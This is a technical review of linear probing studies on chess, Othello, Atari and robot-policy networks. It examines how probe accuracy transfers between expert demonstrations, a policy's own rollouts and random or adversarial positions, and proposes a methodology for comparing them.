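Chawla and colleagues provide the clearest case of a board probe failing on rare sequences. The network they probed had trained on both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, a variant in which discs disappear and a player can also move next to any disc of their own color. The same moves can be legal in both games yet lead to different boards.

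The DelFlank board probe was accurate on random DelFlank games, but on sequences legal in both variants, its accuracy at layer 5 was about 67%, while a probe for the ordinary board reached about 99%. Such sequences are rare in DelFlank. Out of 20 million random games, Chawla and colleagues expected about 19,500 to remain legal under the ordinary rules after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most about one beyond move 12. A network can therefore treat a longer sequence of this kind as ordinary Othello with little risk of error.

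The researchers then added a vector at layer 2 that pushed the network toward DelFlank. The accuracy of the unchanged DelFlank probe at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%, so at least part of the loss of accuracy came from what the network computed. Refitting the probe could have supported a similar conclusion if it had failed to restore the accuracy, but this experiment also showed that an earlier layer influences the loss.

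This kind of failure needn't occur when a chess policy plays its own games, because each sequence of moves leads to only one board. The failure shows that a network can stop maintaining a representation that its training data rarely required. A policy trained on expert games could conceivably do something similar in positions that experts avoid, but its training would still reward tracking where the pieces are.

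Chawla and colleagues also used probes trained on one variant to edit boards in another. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even between ordinary Othello and DelFlank, where the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. This suggests that a probe can keep much of its causal effect under new rules. The experiment doesn't measure how many squares a probe for one variant reads correctly in another, and successful edits don't guarantee accurate readings.

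A third experiment shows how direct transfer can fail even though a refit would work. The researchers trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled names for the squares. The board directions for the two versions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. A single rotation per layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled directions. The network represented the two boards in the same way except for this rotation, so a probe trained on one version would presumably misread the other without rotating the activations first. Drift between expert games and rollouts leaves the notation unchanged and is unlikely to rotate the activations this much.

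### Data from random and trained agents

Well before the recent work on chess, researchers running probing studies on video games had to choose an agent to collect their data. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a benchmark from 22 Atari games, using the console's memory to label features such as the position of a ball or the number of lives left. They collected one dataset with an agent that acted at random and another with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which took a random action 20% of the time to add variety.

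The probed networks had learned to represent the screen and didn't choose the actions. On data from random agents, linear probes on networks trained with the paper's proposed method had an average F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.44 for probes on an untrained network. The methods ranked similarly on data from the trained agent. The paper reports results for each dataset separately, so it doesn't show whether a probe trained on one works on the other.

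The average scores for the two datasets may not cover the same features, because Anand and colleagues removed any feature whose values varied too little in the data. For example, a random agent may never reach the second room of a game, so the room number would be constant and excluded. A better player might visit several rooms, in which case the room number would count toward the average. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng et al., 2023) later used random agents, citing Anand and colleagues' suggestion that they can be a better choice than trained ones.

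*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) addresses the effect of the agent's behavior more directly. It studies reinforcement-learning agents in environments with a hidden state that changes according to fixed rules. One linear probe uses the agent's own rollouts, and another uses random play. The paper explains that high accuracy on the agent's rollouts can have two causes: the network may track the hidden state, or the agent may simply stay in a few states that are easy to guess. To adjust for guessing, it reports

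$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{acc} - \mathrm{maj}}{1 - \mathrm{maj}},$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the probe's accuracy and $\mathrm{maj}$ is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

Suppose the agent spends 90% of its time in one state and the probe is 95% accurate on its rollouts. In random play, the most common state accounts for 40% of the data and the probe is 85% accurate. Accuracy is ten points lower in random play, but recovery, the fraction of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state, is higher, at 0.75 compared with 0.50. The same adjustment would help with a feature such as castling, which may be almost certain by a given move in expert games and less predictable in a policy's own games.

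### Robot policies on demonstrations and rollouts

The closest published test of transfer from demonstrations to rollouts comes from robotics. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 demonstrations of ten simulated tasks. They then recorded its activations on 300 successful demonstrations of six of these tasks and trained a linear probe to predict the fraction of the task remaining. The label at step $t$ of a $T$-step demonstration is $1 - t/T$.

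The researchers applied the probe to 600 of the policy's own rollouts, half of them successful. They compared the probe's estimate of how much of the task remained with how much normally remains after the same number of steps. If demonstrations last 100 steps on average, 40% should remain at step 60. If the probe reads 70% at that step, the robot seems to be behind schedule, and a large enough delay counts as a predicted failure.

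Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 in separate tests on real robots. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe never trained on a failure, so these results are good evidence that something it learned from demonstrations remains useful when the policy acts on its own.

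The score doesn't measure how accurately the probe estimates progress in rollouts. When a robot drops an object, it may fall behind schedule and the probe may correctly report this, or the probe may be inaccurate on the unfamiliar scene and happen to underestimate progress. Either would help the monitor detect the failure, so a probe can become less accurate on unfamiliar positions and still be a good failure detector.

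Successful rollouts would allow a more direct measurement, because once the task is complete, its length is known and each step can be labeled. The transfer gap would be the difference between the probe's performance on these rollouts and on held-out demonstrations. This gap would need careful interpretation, because a policy that works more slowly than the demonstrations can have a different share of its time left in an identical scene. The measurement would also leave out failed rollouts, where the gap is probably largest.

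*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) uses labels that avoid the problem of timing. Its researchers wrote programs that check facts about the simulated scene, such as whether a bowl is on the table, and paired the results with activations from the robot policy OpenVLA. They recorded the activations while the policy acted, repeating each of ten tasks until it had succeeded five times. They trained the probes only on successful rollouts, which probably resemble the demonstrations more than failed ones do. The same programs could label failed rollouts and replayed demonstrations, so the setup could support a full test of transfer that includes refitting the probes.

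## What happens to policy and probe on random, rare and adversarial positions

In unfamiliar positions, a policy can make illegal moves even when a probe on its activations decodes the board accurately enough to show that those moves are illegal. Most of the evidence comes from Balogh and Jelasity, who played their 24 chess networks against several kinds of opponent and counted how often the networks failed to reply with a legal move. A network trained on human games failed much more often when the game began with random moves. Two other experiments suggest that unfamiliar positions reduce the quality of a policy's moves more than their legality, and that a strange opening changes what a network infers about the players.

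### Opponents that play only legal moves

The 24 networks are all 12-layer GPT-2 models with 86 million parameters. Each was trained on one of six collections of games with one of four objectives. The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction. The second trains the network to give every legal choice the same probability. This discards the players' preferences, so the result is no longer an imitation policy in the usual sense. The other two objectives are the first two with a jointly trained board probe added.

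Balogh and Jelasity call a policy *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that doesn't end the game. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so they had an opponent look for one. The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. The network plays Black and always chooses its most probable continuation, legal or not. Each test consists of 1,000 games. To keep the games from being identical, each starts from a different ten-move opening (five moves by each player) from the network's training data.

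The strongest of the five opponents looks one reply ahead. After history $h$, it plays the legal move $a$ that maximizes

$$\max_{b\ \text{illegal}} \hat\pi(b \mid h, a),$$

the probability of the network's most likely illegal reply. If that reply has a probability of 2% after one White move and 30% after another, the attacker plays the second. The network may still prefer a legal move, but the attacker repeats the search every turn and only has to succeed once.

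A second attacker plays the legal move after which the board probe has the highest loss, on the theory that a network with a wrong internal board should make illegal moves. A third, from Vafa and colleagues, plays the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability. This steers the game toward unfamiliar positions without targeting a particular error.

The remaining two opponents are baselines. One plays random legal moves, and the other plays the legal move to which the network assigns the highest probability for White. Against the second, the network is effectively playing itself, except that White never makes an illegal move. This test is the closest of the five to an ordinary rollout.

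Most of the networks failed in nearly every game against at least one opponent. The network trained on next-token prediction with 10 million random games failed in 97% of games against the strongest attacker, while the one trained the same way on 16 million Lichess games failed in about 39%. A variant of the attack that maximizes the total probability of all illegal replies raised the Lichess network's failure rate to 48%. That network failed in 10.7% of games against an opponent playing random moves and 28.7% against one playing the network's own preferred moves.

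### Illegal moves and wrongly predicted endings

The network fails more often against its own moves than against random ones, mostly because of how failure is defined. Besides illegal moves, Balogh and Jelasity count it as a failure when the network predicts the end-of-game token before the game is over. The table separates the two kinds of failure for the Lichess network. The last row divides the number of illegal moves by the number of moves the network made, which is about half the length of the game.

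| | Random opponent | Network's own preferred moves |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any failure | 10.7% | 28.7% |
| Illegal move | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Wrongly predicted ending | 2.4% | 21.2% |
| Unclassified | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Average length after the opening | 50 moves | 85 moves |
| Illegal moves per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Counting only illegal moves reverses the comparison. The network makes them nearly three times as often per decision against random play as in near self-play. If every unclassified failure were an illegal move, the rates would be 3.3 per thousand against random play and 1.8 in near self-play. On human test games, 1.5 of the network's predictions per thousand were illegal. Positions from near self-play therefore don't seem much harder for this network than human positions, although it is unclear from the paper whether the figure for human games includes wrongly predicted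 endings.

A policy that wrongly predicts the end of a game may still be imitating people well. About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules end them, usually because a player resigns, and the training data use the same token for both kinds of ending. A policy that imitates people should therefore sometimes predict a resignation, and doing so doesn't mean that it has lost track of the board.

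Resignations can't explain all of these predictions. The network trained on 8 million Stockfish games never saw a resignation, but when its opponent played the network's own preferred moves, it predicted a false ending in 13.6% of games and made an illegal move in only 4.5%. Networks were also bad at recognizing real endings. The Lichess network predicted the end at the right point, and nowhere earlier, in only 31% of games that ended in checkmate or stalemate.

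Balogh and Jelasity don't explain the unclassified failures, but these are most common for the networks whose games run longest. For example, the Lichess network trained to give legal choices equal probability failed in 91.4% of games against random moves, yet the two categories account for only 16.7%. Those games lasted 132 moves on average. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that point, which probably explains most of the unclassified failures. A history can therefore be off-distribution because it is long, even if the board is ordinary.

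The failure rate also depends on the rule for picking moves. When the Lichess network sampled from its four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one, its failure rate rose from 28.7% to 62.3% against its own preferred moves and from 10.7% to 24.6% against random ones. The paper doesn't separate these failures into illegal moves and false endings. False endings may account for much of the increase, because sampling can pick the end-of-game token whenever it ranks in the top four.

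### After a random opening

Balogh and Jelasity then replaced the openings from the training data with random legal moves. The table shows how often the Lichess network failed, counting both illegal moves and false endings as failures.

| How White chooses its moves | 10 moves from training games | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
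| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Least likely move | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Network's own preferred move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Highest probe loss | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The network evidently hadn't learned to follow the rules equally well in every position. But unfamiliarity may not explain the whole increase, because the random openings were also two to six times as long as the ordinary ones. Longer openings bring the game closer to the 150-move limit and give the network more moves to keep track of. Testing the network on openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves from human games would show how much of the increase comes from length alone.

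When playing against its own preferred moves, the network failed less often after 20 random moves than after an ordinary opening. But failures include both predicted resignations and illegal moves, and there are no separate figures for each. The network may have predicted fewer resignations while making more illegal moves, so this row provides little evidence about how a random opening affects legality in ordinary rollouts.

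### Do policies trained on strong games return to familiar positions?

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that policies trained on strong games look sounder than they are because their games tend to return to familiar positions. Good players choose among only a few moves in most positions. A network that imitates them concentrates its probability on those moves, which lead to the kinds of position that appeared in training, so it seldom reaches the positions in which it would fail. A network trained on random games spreads its probability over all the legal moves, so its play doesn't steer games toward particular kinds of position.

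If this is right, drift in rollouts could stay well below the bound $te$, which also covers policies that never return to familiar positions. But the random openings test the hypothesis only indirectly. The Lichess network fails more often when a game starts in an unfamiliar position, which would be true whether or not its games later became more ordinary. A more direct test would be to measure drift with a classifier at each move after a random opening. If the classifier became less accurate as the policy kept playing, the games would be returning to familiar positions.

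Concentrated probabilities could also make a policy look sound without any return. Suppose a policy gives one good legal move a probability of 60%. An attacker then has to find a position in which some illegal move overtakes it. If a policy trained on random games gives each of 30 legal moves about 3%, an illegal move with 4% is enough. The second policy may represent the rules just as well and still fail far more often when it always plays its most probable move. (More than half of the failures of the network trained on 10 million random games were false endings under the strongest attack, so illegal moves are only part of that comparison too.)

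### Legal on the probe's board?

The attacker that maximizes the probe's loss was the weakest opponent of the Lichess network, weaker even than the one that moved at random. But it did mislead the probes. An appendix plot of their accuracy by move number shows it falling below the level on ordinary test games once the attacker takes over. So Balogh and Jelasity did measure a board probe's accuracy in live games where the policy chooses half the moves, but only against an opponent that selects positions where the probe does badly. The drop shows that legal play can reach such positions, but not how often ordinary rollouts do. The researchers did not refit the probes.

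They also checked whether each illegal move would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. For the Lichess network under this attack, that was true of 19.3% of illegal moves. The other 81% were illegal on the probe's board as well, so a player who saw that board and knew the rules would not have made them. (One sentence in the paper describes the 19.3% the other way around, but the table's caption and the paper's conclusion both fit the reading given here.)

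The attack succeeded in at most about 60 of the 1,000 games, so the 81% has a standard error of around 5 points. The test is also easier than reading the whole board. If the network tries to move a rook through a pawn, the probe only has to place the pawn correctly for the move to count as illegal. Mistakes elsewhere make no difference, and a mistake about the rook could make the move illegal for the wrong reason. The result shows that the probe's errors can't account for most of the illegal moves, but it doesn't show that the probe read those boards accurately.

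The two kinds of error coincided more often in weaker networks. For the network trained on next-token prediction with 500,000 human games, 30.5% of illegal moves were legal on the board the probe decoded, compared with 2.3% for the jointly trained Lichess network, whose probe was almost perfect on ordinary games.

The types of illegal move also suggest that many errors aren't about where the pieces stand. Balogh and Jelasity sorted failures into seven types, and only two clearly require a wrong internal board: moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. In every network, the most common types included trying to move a piece that was blocked or couldn't leave its square because of a check, and a mixed group of errors such as jumping over a piece or castling illegally. These could come from a wrong internal board, or from a correct one and a mistake about the rules.

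An earlier paper, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021), found a similar difference without training a probe. Its notation gives the starting and ending square of each move, so a researcher can supply the starting square and see where the network would move the piece. With 200,000 training games, the network chose a legal destination 97.7% of the time for the piece that the human player moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other pieces that had a legal move.

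Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a network on games in which some moves included a letter for the type of piece. Given a game and the letter N, for example, this network predicts a square from which a knight can move. When the piece was chosen without regard to the player's next move, the network named a correct starting square 99.6% of the time but a legal destination only 93.1% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because the first task accepts either knight when both can move. All the positions came from human games, so only the choice of piece was unusual.

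### Why the last layer may give a misleading answer

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes decode have no causal role in predicting moves in most of the networks. Besides the weak attack, they cite a comparison of gradients. For each history, they calculated the change to the last layer's activation that would reduce the probe's loss and the change that would reduce the move predictor's loss. In the Lichess network, the directions of these two changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.034, where 0 means they are at right angles.

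This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost any two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically around $\pm 1/\sqrt{768}$, or $\pm 0.036$. The gradients also depend on the errors that remain. If the probe's remaining error is about a rook on a1 and the move predictor's is about which of two good knight moves was played, there is little reason to expect the gradients to point the same way, even if both models rely on the same representation of the other pieces.

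A larger problem is that the probes read only the last layer. The network may use its internal board in the middle layers to work out a move, after which the copy in the last layer no longer affects anything. Karvonen's experiments fit this account. He chose a piece that the network was about to move and used the probe's direction to erase it from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He then checked whether the network's new moves were legal on a board without that piece.

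Without an edit, only 41.0% of the moves by the eight-layer version of Karvonen's network were legal on the altered board, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. An edit at the fifth layer raised this to 85.5%, but one at the last layer raised it to only 42.5%. In that network, the board decoded from the middle layers strongly affected its moves, while the board decoded from the last layer had almost no effect, even though a probe could read it in both places. The same may not be true of Balogh and Jelasity's, because the networks differ in size and notation. Attacking a probe at a middle layer would better test whether the probe's errors lead to illegal moves.

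Adding a joint probe during training may also have helped more than Balogh and Jelasity suggest. They describe its effect on soundness as negligible, and the differences were small after ordinary openings. But after 60 random moves, the jointly trained Lichess network failed in 34.3% of games against random play, compared with 49.5% for the ordinary one. With 1,000 games per test, a gap of 15 points is too large to be explained by the choice of openings. However, each figure comes from a single trained network, and training the same design again could produce a different gap.

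The attacks don't depend on the GPT-2 design, since they also worked on 24 networks with the LLaMA architecture. The strongest attack on the LLaMA version of the Lichess next-token network succeeded in 65.9% of games after ordinary openings, and the attack on the probe succeeded in 9.6%. Balogh and Jelasity didn't repeat the comparison of gradients or the check against the probe's board on these networks, so the evidence that probe and policy fail separately comes only from GPT-2.

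### A policy that sees the board

A board-input policy can't lose track of the pieces as a history-input policy can, so its illegal moves are better evidence of how well it applies the rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tested a board-input network with 270 million parameters that imitates Stockfish's moves. The researchers removed from its training data every position with more pieces of one type than a game begins with, such as three white queens, or with two bishops of one player on squares of the same color. They then tested the network on those positions and on several others it had not trained on.

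| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-color bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-color bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
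| 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Agreement with Stockfish fell much further than move legality, but the researchers point out that agreement also depends on how many good moves a position offers. A Lichess puzzle normally has one good solution, and agreement there dropped by less than three points. A starting position has many reasonable first moves. In Chess960 starts, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, but this is easy to achieve with at most 20 legal moves. With many knights against a lone king, many moves presumably win, so the network probably played better than the 2% agreement suggests.

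Full games give a better idea of how much strength the network loses. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. A 2026 version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, likewise describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

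These percentages look much better than Balogh and Jelasity's, mainly because they count single moves instead of whole games. In its Chess960 games, the board-input network made legal moves 99.36% of the time. At that rate, about 15% of games with 25 decisions would contain an illegal move. The history-input Lichess network failed in 24.4% of games of roughly comparable length after 20 random moves, including false endings. The two policies faced different positions and opponents, but the apparent gap mostly disappears when both are measured per game.

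On the unfamiliar puzzles, the board-input network's only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, in 4 of the 342 puzzles that contained one. The network had received the exact position, so an illegal move alone doesn't imply that a network lacks information about the board. The study didn't use probes, and the concept probes that lost accuracy in Chess960 read a different network.

### Random openings make the players look weak

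A policy can also play worse after a random opening because it predicts the moves of weaker players. Karvonen had the 16-layer network play 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish from the normal starting position, and another 5,000 after 20 random moves. With draws counted as half a win, its win rate was 69.6% from the normal start and 16.7% after the random moves.

The network must have played much worse than usual, because unlucky openings can't explain a drop this large. Random moves by both sides should favor White about as often as Black, so a player only as strong as this Stockfish would still score around 50%.

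Karvonen's explanation is that the network had learned to predict the moves of players at many levels, and it predicted more weak moves because random moves resemble the play of very weak players. The probe for player skill classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. This result alone is uncertain evidence for that explanation, because these games were unlike any in the probe's training data, and their unusual activations could be classified as low-skill for some other reason.

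An intervention provides stronger evidence. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this *skill vector* to the activations after a random opening raised the network's win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%, which recovers half of the drop caused by the opening. Subtracting the vector instead lowered the win rate to 5.9%.

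| | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The vector barely helped from the normal starting position, so it doesn't improve play equally everywhere. This fits the idea that the random opening had suppressed an ability the network still had. But the vector comes from a simple difference between two groups of games that may differ in more than skill, so it could instead have offset some other effect of unusual activations. Adding other vectors of the same size would help rule this out.

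A good imitator of human games should predict weak moves after weak-looking moves, so a lower win rate after a random opening doesn't reliably show that the policy has misread the board. Imitating weak players doesn't directly explain the illegal moves in Balogh and Jelasity's tests, because weak players' recorded moves are legal too. It could contribute indirectly. Weak players are harder to predict, so a network imitating them may give its most likely legal move less probability, which makes it easier for an illegal move to rank first.

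Karvonen doesn't report the board probe's accuracy on games with random openings. The skill vector recovered half of the lost win rate, and a less accurate internal representation of the board could account for some of the rest.

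## Choosing where to record activations

The best positions for a probing study depend on its purpose. Expert games suit comparisons between policies, the policy's own games show what the network represents while it plays, and unfamiliar positions reveal failures that ordinary games rarely trigger. A procedure for comparing all three has to combine steps that researchers have used separately with others supported only by reasoning.

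### The case for each source

Demonstration positions stay the same whichever network processes them. If two policies each play their own games, one may get a lower probe score because it reaches more positions that are hard to read. If both are probed on the same human games, any difference in score must come from the networks or the probes. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* followed one network through its training this way, so the positions did not change as the network did. It found that many human concepts became predictable from the activations at around the time that AlphaZero's opening knowledge was developing fastest.

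Demonstrations and published puzzles also have most of the existing expert labels. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of concepts in AlphaZero, collected positions from several sources, including Strategic Test Suite puzzles sorted into 15 themes and 30,000 unlabeled positions from AlphaZero's own games.

Rollouts are the right choice when a researcher wants to use the probe to explain or monitor the policy's own moves. If the policy blunders at move 35, the researcher needs to know whether the probe is reliable in games like that one. Unlike demonstrations, rollouts include the consequences of the policy's earlier mistakes and of the rule for picking moves. But the result applies only to one combination of policy, opponent and rule, so the researcher needs new rollouts after training the policy further.

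An experiment on taxi routes makes the clearest case for recording activations in unfamiliar positions. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan. A linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, and 99% of the network's own routes were valid. When they gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the network rated lowest, only 6% of its routes were valid. A network trained on random walks through the city still produced valid routes practically every time under the same disturbance. Neither the probe nor the undisturbed routes had revealed the first network's weakness. But the weakness had little effect on undisturbed routes, and a chess probe that fails after 20 random moves may likewise be reliable in nearly every game the policy normally plays.

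Unusual positions can also show where errors concentrate. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied networks that predict the effects of actions in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The test set was 1,000 episodes from a random policy designed to cover a wide range of states. In the pole task, errors were largest at high velocities. A competent controller would spend most of its time near balance and moving slowly, so its own episodes would contain few of these high-error states.

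The table matches each source to the questions it answers best. These pairings follow from the arguments above, and no experiment has compared them.

| Question | Positions for the main test |
|---|---|
| Does imitation training lead a network to represent the board? | Held-out demonstrations |
| Which of two policies represents a feature better? | One fixed set for both, usually demonstrations |
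| Can the probe explain or monitor the policy's moves? | Rollouts with the opponent and move-picking rule of actual use |
| Does the probe read the feature or a correlated one? | Positions where the two disagree, from any source |
| When does the representation fail? | Random or adversarial games, with rollouts for comparison |

### Generating the games

Before generating rollouts, the researcher should fix the opponent, the starting positions and the rule for picking moves. A sensible default is for the policy to play both sides from the normal starting position, sampling from its full move probabilities. Under these conditions, a perfect imitator would reproduce the demonstrations apart from how games end, so any other drift comes from the network's errors. If people will use the policy differently, for example by always taking its most probable move, a second set of rollouts should match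 that use. This advice is based on reasoning, not established practice.

Published studies have avoided repeated games by sampling moves and varying the openings. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) did both, because AlphaZero is nearly deterministic. For the first 20 individual moves of each game, AlphaZero sampled from a softmax over its search's visit counts, and after that it played its top choice. The study also generated 1,000 games from fixed openings. Balogh and Jelasity also varied the openings, and when they let their networks sample moves, they repeated each test with three random seeds.

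For off-distribution games, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) suggests a suitable design. An exploratory policy first takes the agent to unusual but reachable states, and then the agent acts on its own. In chess, the exploratory policy can simply play random legal moves. Activations recorded right after the random moves should be kept separate from those recorded 20 moves later, because comparing them shows whether the probe's accuracy recovers once the agent takes over.

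The study also needs a rule for illegal moves. The simplest option is to stop the game at the first one and keep the history before it, and the study should report how many games ended this way. Drawing another move instead would produce longer games, but the unaided policy could not have played them.

### Labels on new positions

Labeling board features on new positions takes almost no effort. Toshniwal and colleagues used python-chess, a free library that implements the rules, for every processing step that required knowledge of chess.

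When positions are built by hand or by a script, their labels should come from running the rules on the finished position, not from what the position was meant to contain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tested whether language models notice illegal chess positions, generated 81 positions labelled "both kings in check". The side not to move was in check in only 25 of them, so at least 56 of the labels were wrong. Of the 67 positions labelled "invalid en passant square", only 33 had one. These mistakes did little harm in that test because every position was illegal for some reason, but they would have ruined a probe for either feature.

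Engine evaluations and expert concepts take longer to obtain. Ten thousand games of 80 moves contain 800,000 positions. At a tenth of a second per position, an engine would need about 22 hours on one processor core. At a minute per position, an expert would need more than 13,000 hours. Labeling one random position per game reduces this to 17 minutes for the engine and 167 hours for the expert, which is still a lot of expert time. Some concepts take an intermediate amount of work to label, because Stockfish has code that computes them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* used this code to build labeled datasets.

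The engine's version and search time have to be the same for every source. Experts should label positions from all sources in one shuffled list, without knowing which source each came from. Otherwise a change in labeling standards could look like a transfer gap.

### Splitting by game and matching by move number

Every position from a game has to go on the same side of the split between training and test data, and games that share material should stay together too. In one experiment in *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of chess programs on very hard puzzles, some variations of a puzzle were in the training set and others were in the test set. A second experiment therefore withheld one puzzle position and all its variations, 17 puzzles in total, and the program solved two of them (11.76%). Vafa and colleagues similarly kept each origin-destination pair in their taxi data on one side of the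 split.

Using three sources creates another way for training material to leak into the test set. If the researcher starts a rollout from the first ten moves of a human game, the rollout and that game share those moves, so they belong on the same side of the train/test split. If a policy repeats an entire game, all the copies belong on one side. Removing the copies from the test set, as Toshniwal and colleagues did with duplicate human games, would change what the accuracy measures, because games the policy plays more often should count more.

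A stricter test withholds whole openings. Li and colleagues skewed the opening moves in 20 million Othello training games so that the network had seen none of the test sequences. It still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. They did this to test the network, but the same kind of split would work for a probe.

The three sources should also have the same mix of move numbers, since probes tend to do worse late in the game. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, recorded activations for their chess probes at only the last five tokens of each game record. If the records were complete games, the probes were trained almost entirely on final positions. Comparing such a set with rollouts from all stages of the game would mix the effect of the source with the effect of the game stage.

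One remedy is to divide the moves into ranges, such as 1–20, 21–40 and so on, and give each range $b$ the same weight $w_b$ in every source $S$:

$$\mathrm{acc}^{w}(S) = \sum_b w_b\,\mathrm{acc}_b(S), \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1.$$

The results should also include the accuracy for each range, because drift grows during a game and its effect may appear only in the later ranges. A policy that trades pieces early reaches different positions partly for that reason, so matching the number of pieces as well would remove this part of the difference. Reporting accuracy for each label value accounts for the changed label frequencies without changing which positions are used.

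The researcher then trains one probe of the same design on each source, with equal numbers of games, and tests all three probes on all three sources. This gives nine accuracies per layer. It also covers the refit test, because the probe trained on rollouts is the refit probe for rollouts. The researcher should also run the untrained-network, input-only and move-number baselines on each source. The nearest published example in chess is Lomasov and colleagues' four combinations of standard chess and Chess960, which leave out transfer from Chess960 to standard chess.

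### Resampling whole games

Positions from the same game aren't independent, so treating them as separate observations makes the results look too precise. Suppose a castling probe is 95% accurate on 1,000 test games with 80 positions each. If all 80,000 positions were independent, the standard error would be 0.08 percentage points. But a probe that misreads whether White has castled may go on misreading it for many moves. If the correlation between its errors in any two positions of a game is $\rho$, and each game has $m$ positions, the standard error grows by a factor of

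$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, it is more than six times as large, at 0.49 points, so a transfer gap of half a point would be well within the noise.

Resampling whole games avoids estimating $\rho$. The researcher draws 1,000 games at random from the 1,000 test games, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a 95% interval for the accuracy. To compare two probes on the same games, the researcher should compute both accuracies on each sample and take the difference, since the same games are probably difficult for both probes. If several games share an opening, the researcher should draw openings instead of single games and include every game with each opening drawn.

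This is ordinary statistics for grouped data and doesn't depend on any finding about chess. It accounts only for the choice of test games. Retraining the probe on resampled training games shows how much the result depends on the choice of training games. Only separately trained networks can show whether the result holds for the training method in general. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained four networks for each condition, which would take a lot of compute for a large chess network but would be practical for a small one.

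### Reading the nine accuracies

The figures in the following table are invented. The probes predict the content of each square. Suppose every demonstration and off-distribution position has 24 pieces, while every rollout position has 16 because the policy trades pieces sooner than people do. Suppose also the probes never mistake an empty square for a piece, so all their errors are on occupied squares. Each cell gives square accuracy, with piece accuracy in parentheses.

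| Probe trained on | Tested on demonstrations | Tested on rollouts | Tested on off-distribution positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 97.0% (92%) | 94.0% (76%) | 85.0% (60%) |
| Rollouts | 97.0% (92%) | 98.0% (92%) | 85.0% (60%) |
| Off-distribution positions | 95.5% (88%) | 97.0% (88%) | 88.0% (68%) |

The demonstration probe's piece accuracy falls from 92% on demonstrations to 76% on rollouts, but the probe trained on rollouts gets 92% there. The rollout activations therefore still contain the information, and the demonstration probe misses some of it. The rollout probe also gets 92% on demonstrations, so one set of directions works for both kinds of game. The demonstration probe presumably learned to use something that correlates with piece placement in human games but not in the policy's. It may also have had too few examples of some pieces on some squares, and training it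 on more games would test this.

The rollout probe gets 97.0% of squares right on demonstrations and 98.0% on rollouts, but this difference is entirely due to label frequencies and doesn't show that the network represents its own games more accurately. The probe's piece accuracy is 92% on both, so it misreads 1.92 squares when there are 24 pieces and 1.28 when there are 16. The same change in frequencies makes the demonstration probe's failure look smaller than it is, since its piece accuracy falls by 16 points but its square accuracy falls by only three.

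Off-distribution positions are a more serious problem for the network. Even the probe trained on them correctly identifies only 68% of their pieces. The same probe correctly identifies 88% of the pieces in the other two sources, so it has learned directions that work, and most of its errors on off-distribution positions probably come from the activations. The demonstration probe's piece accuracy is 32 points lower on off-distribution positions than on demonstrations. Retraining on off-distribution positions recovers eight of these points, and the other 24 are evidence that the network tracks the board less well after unusual moves.

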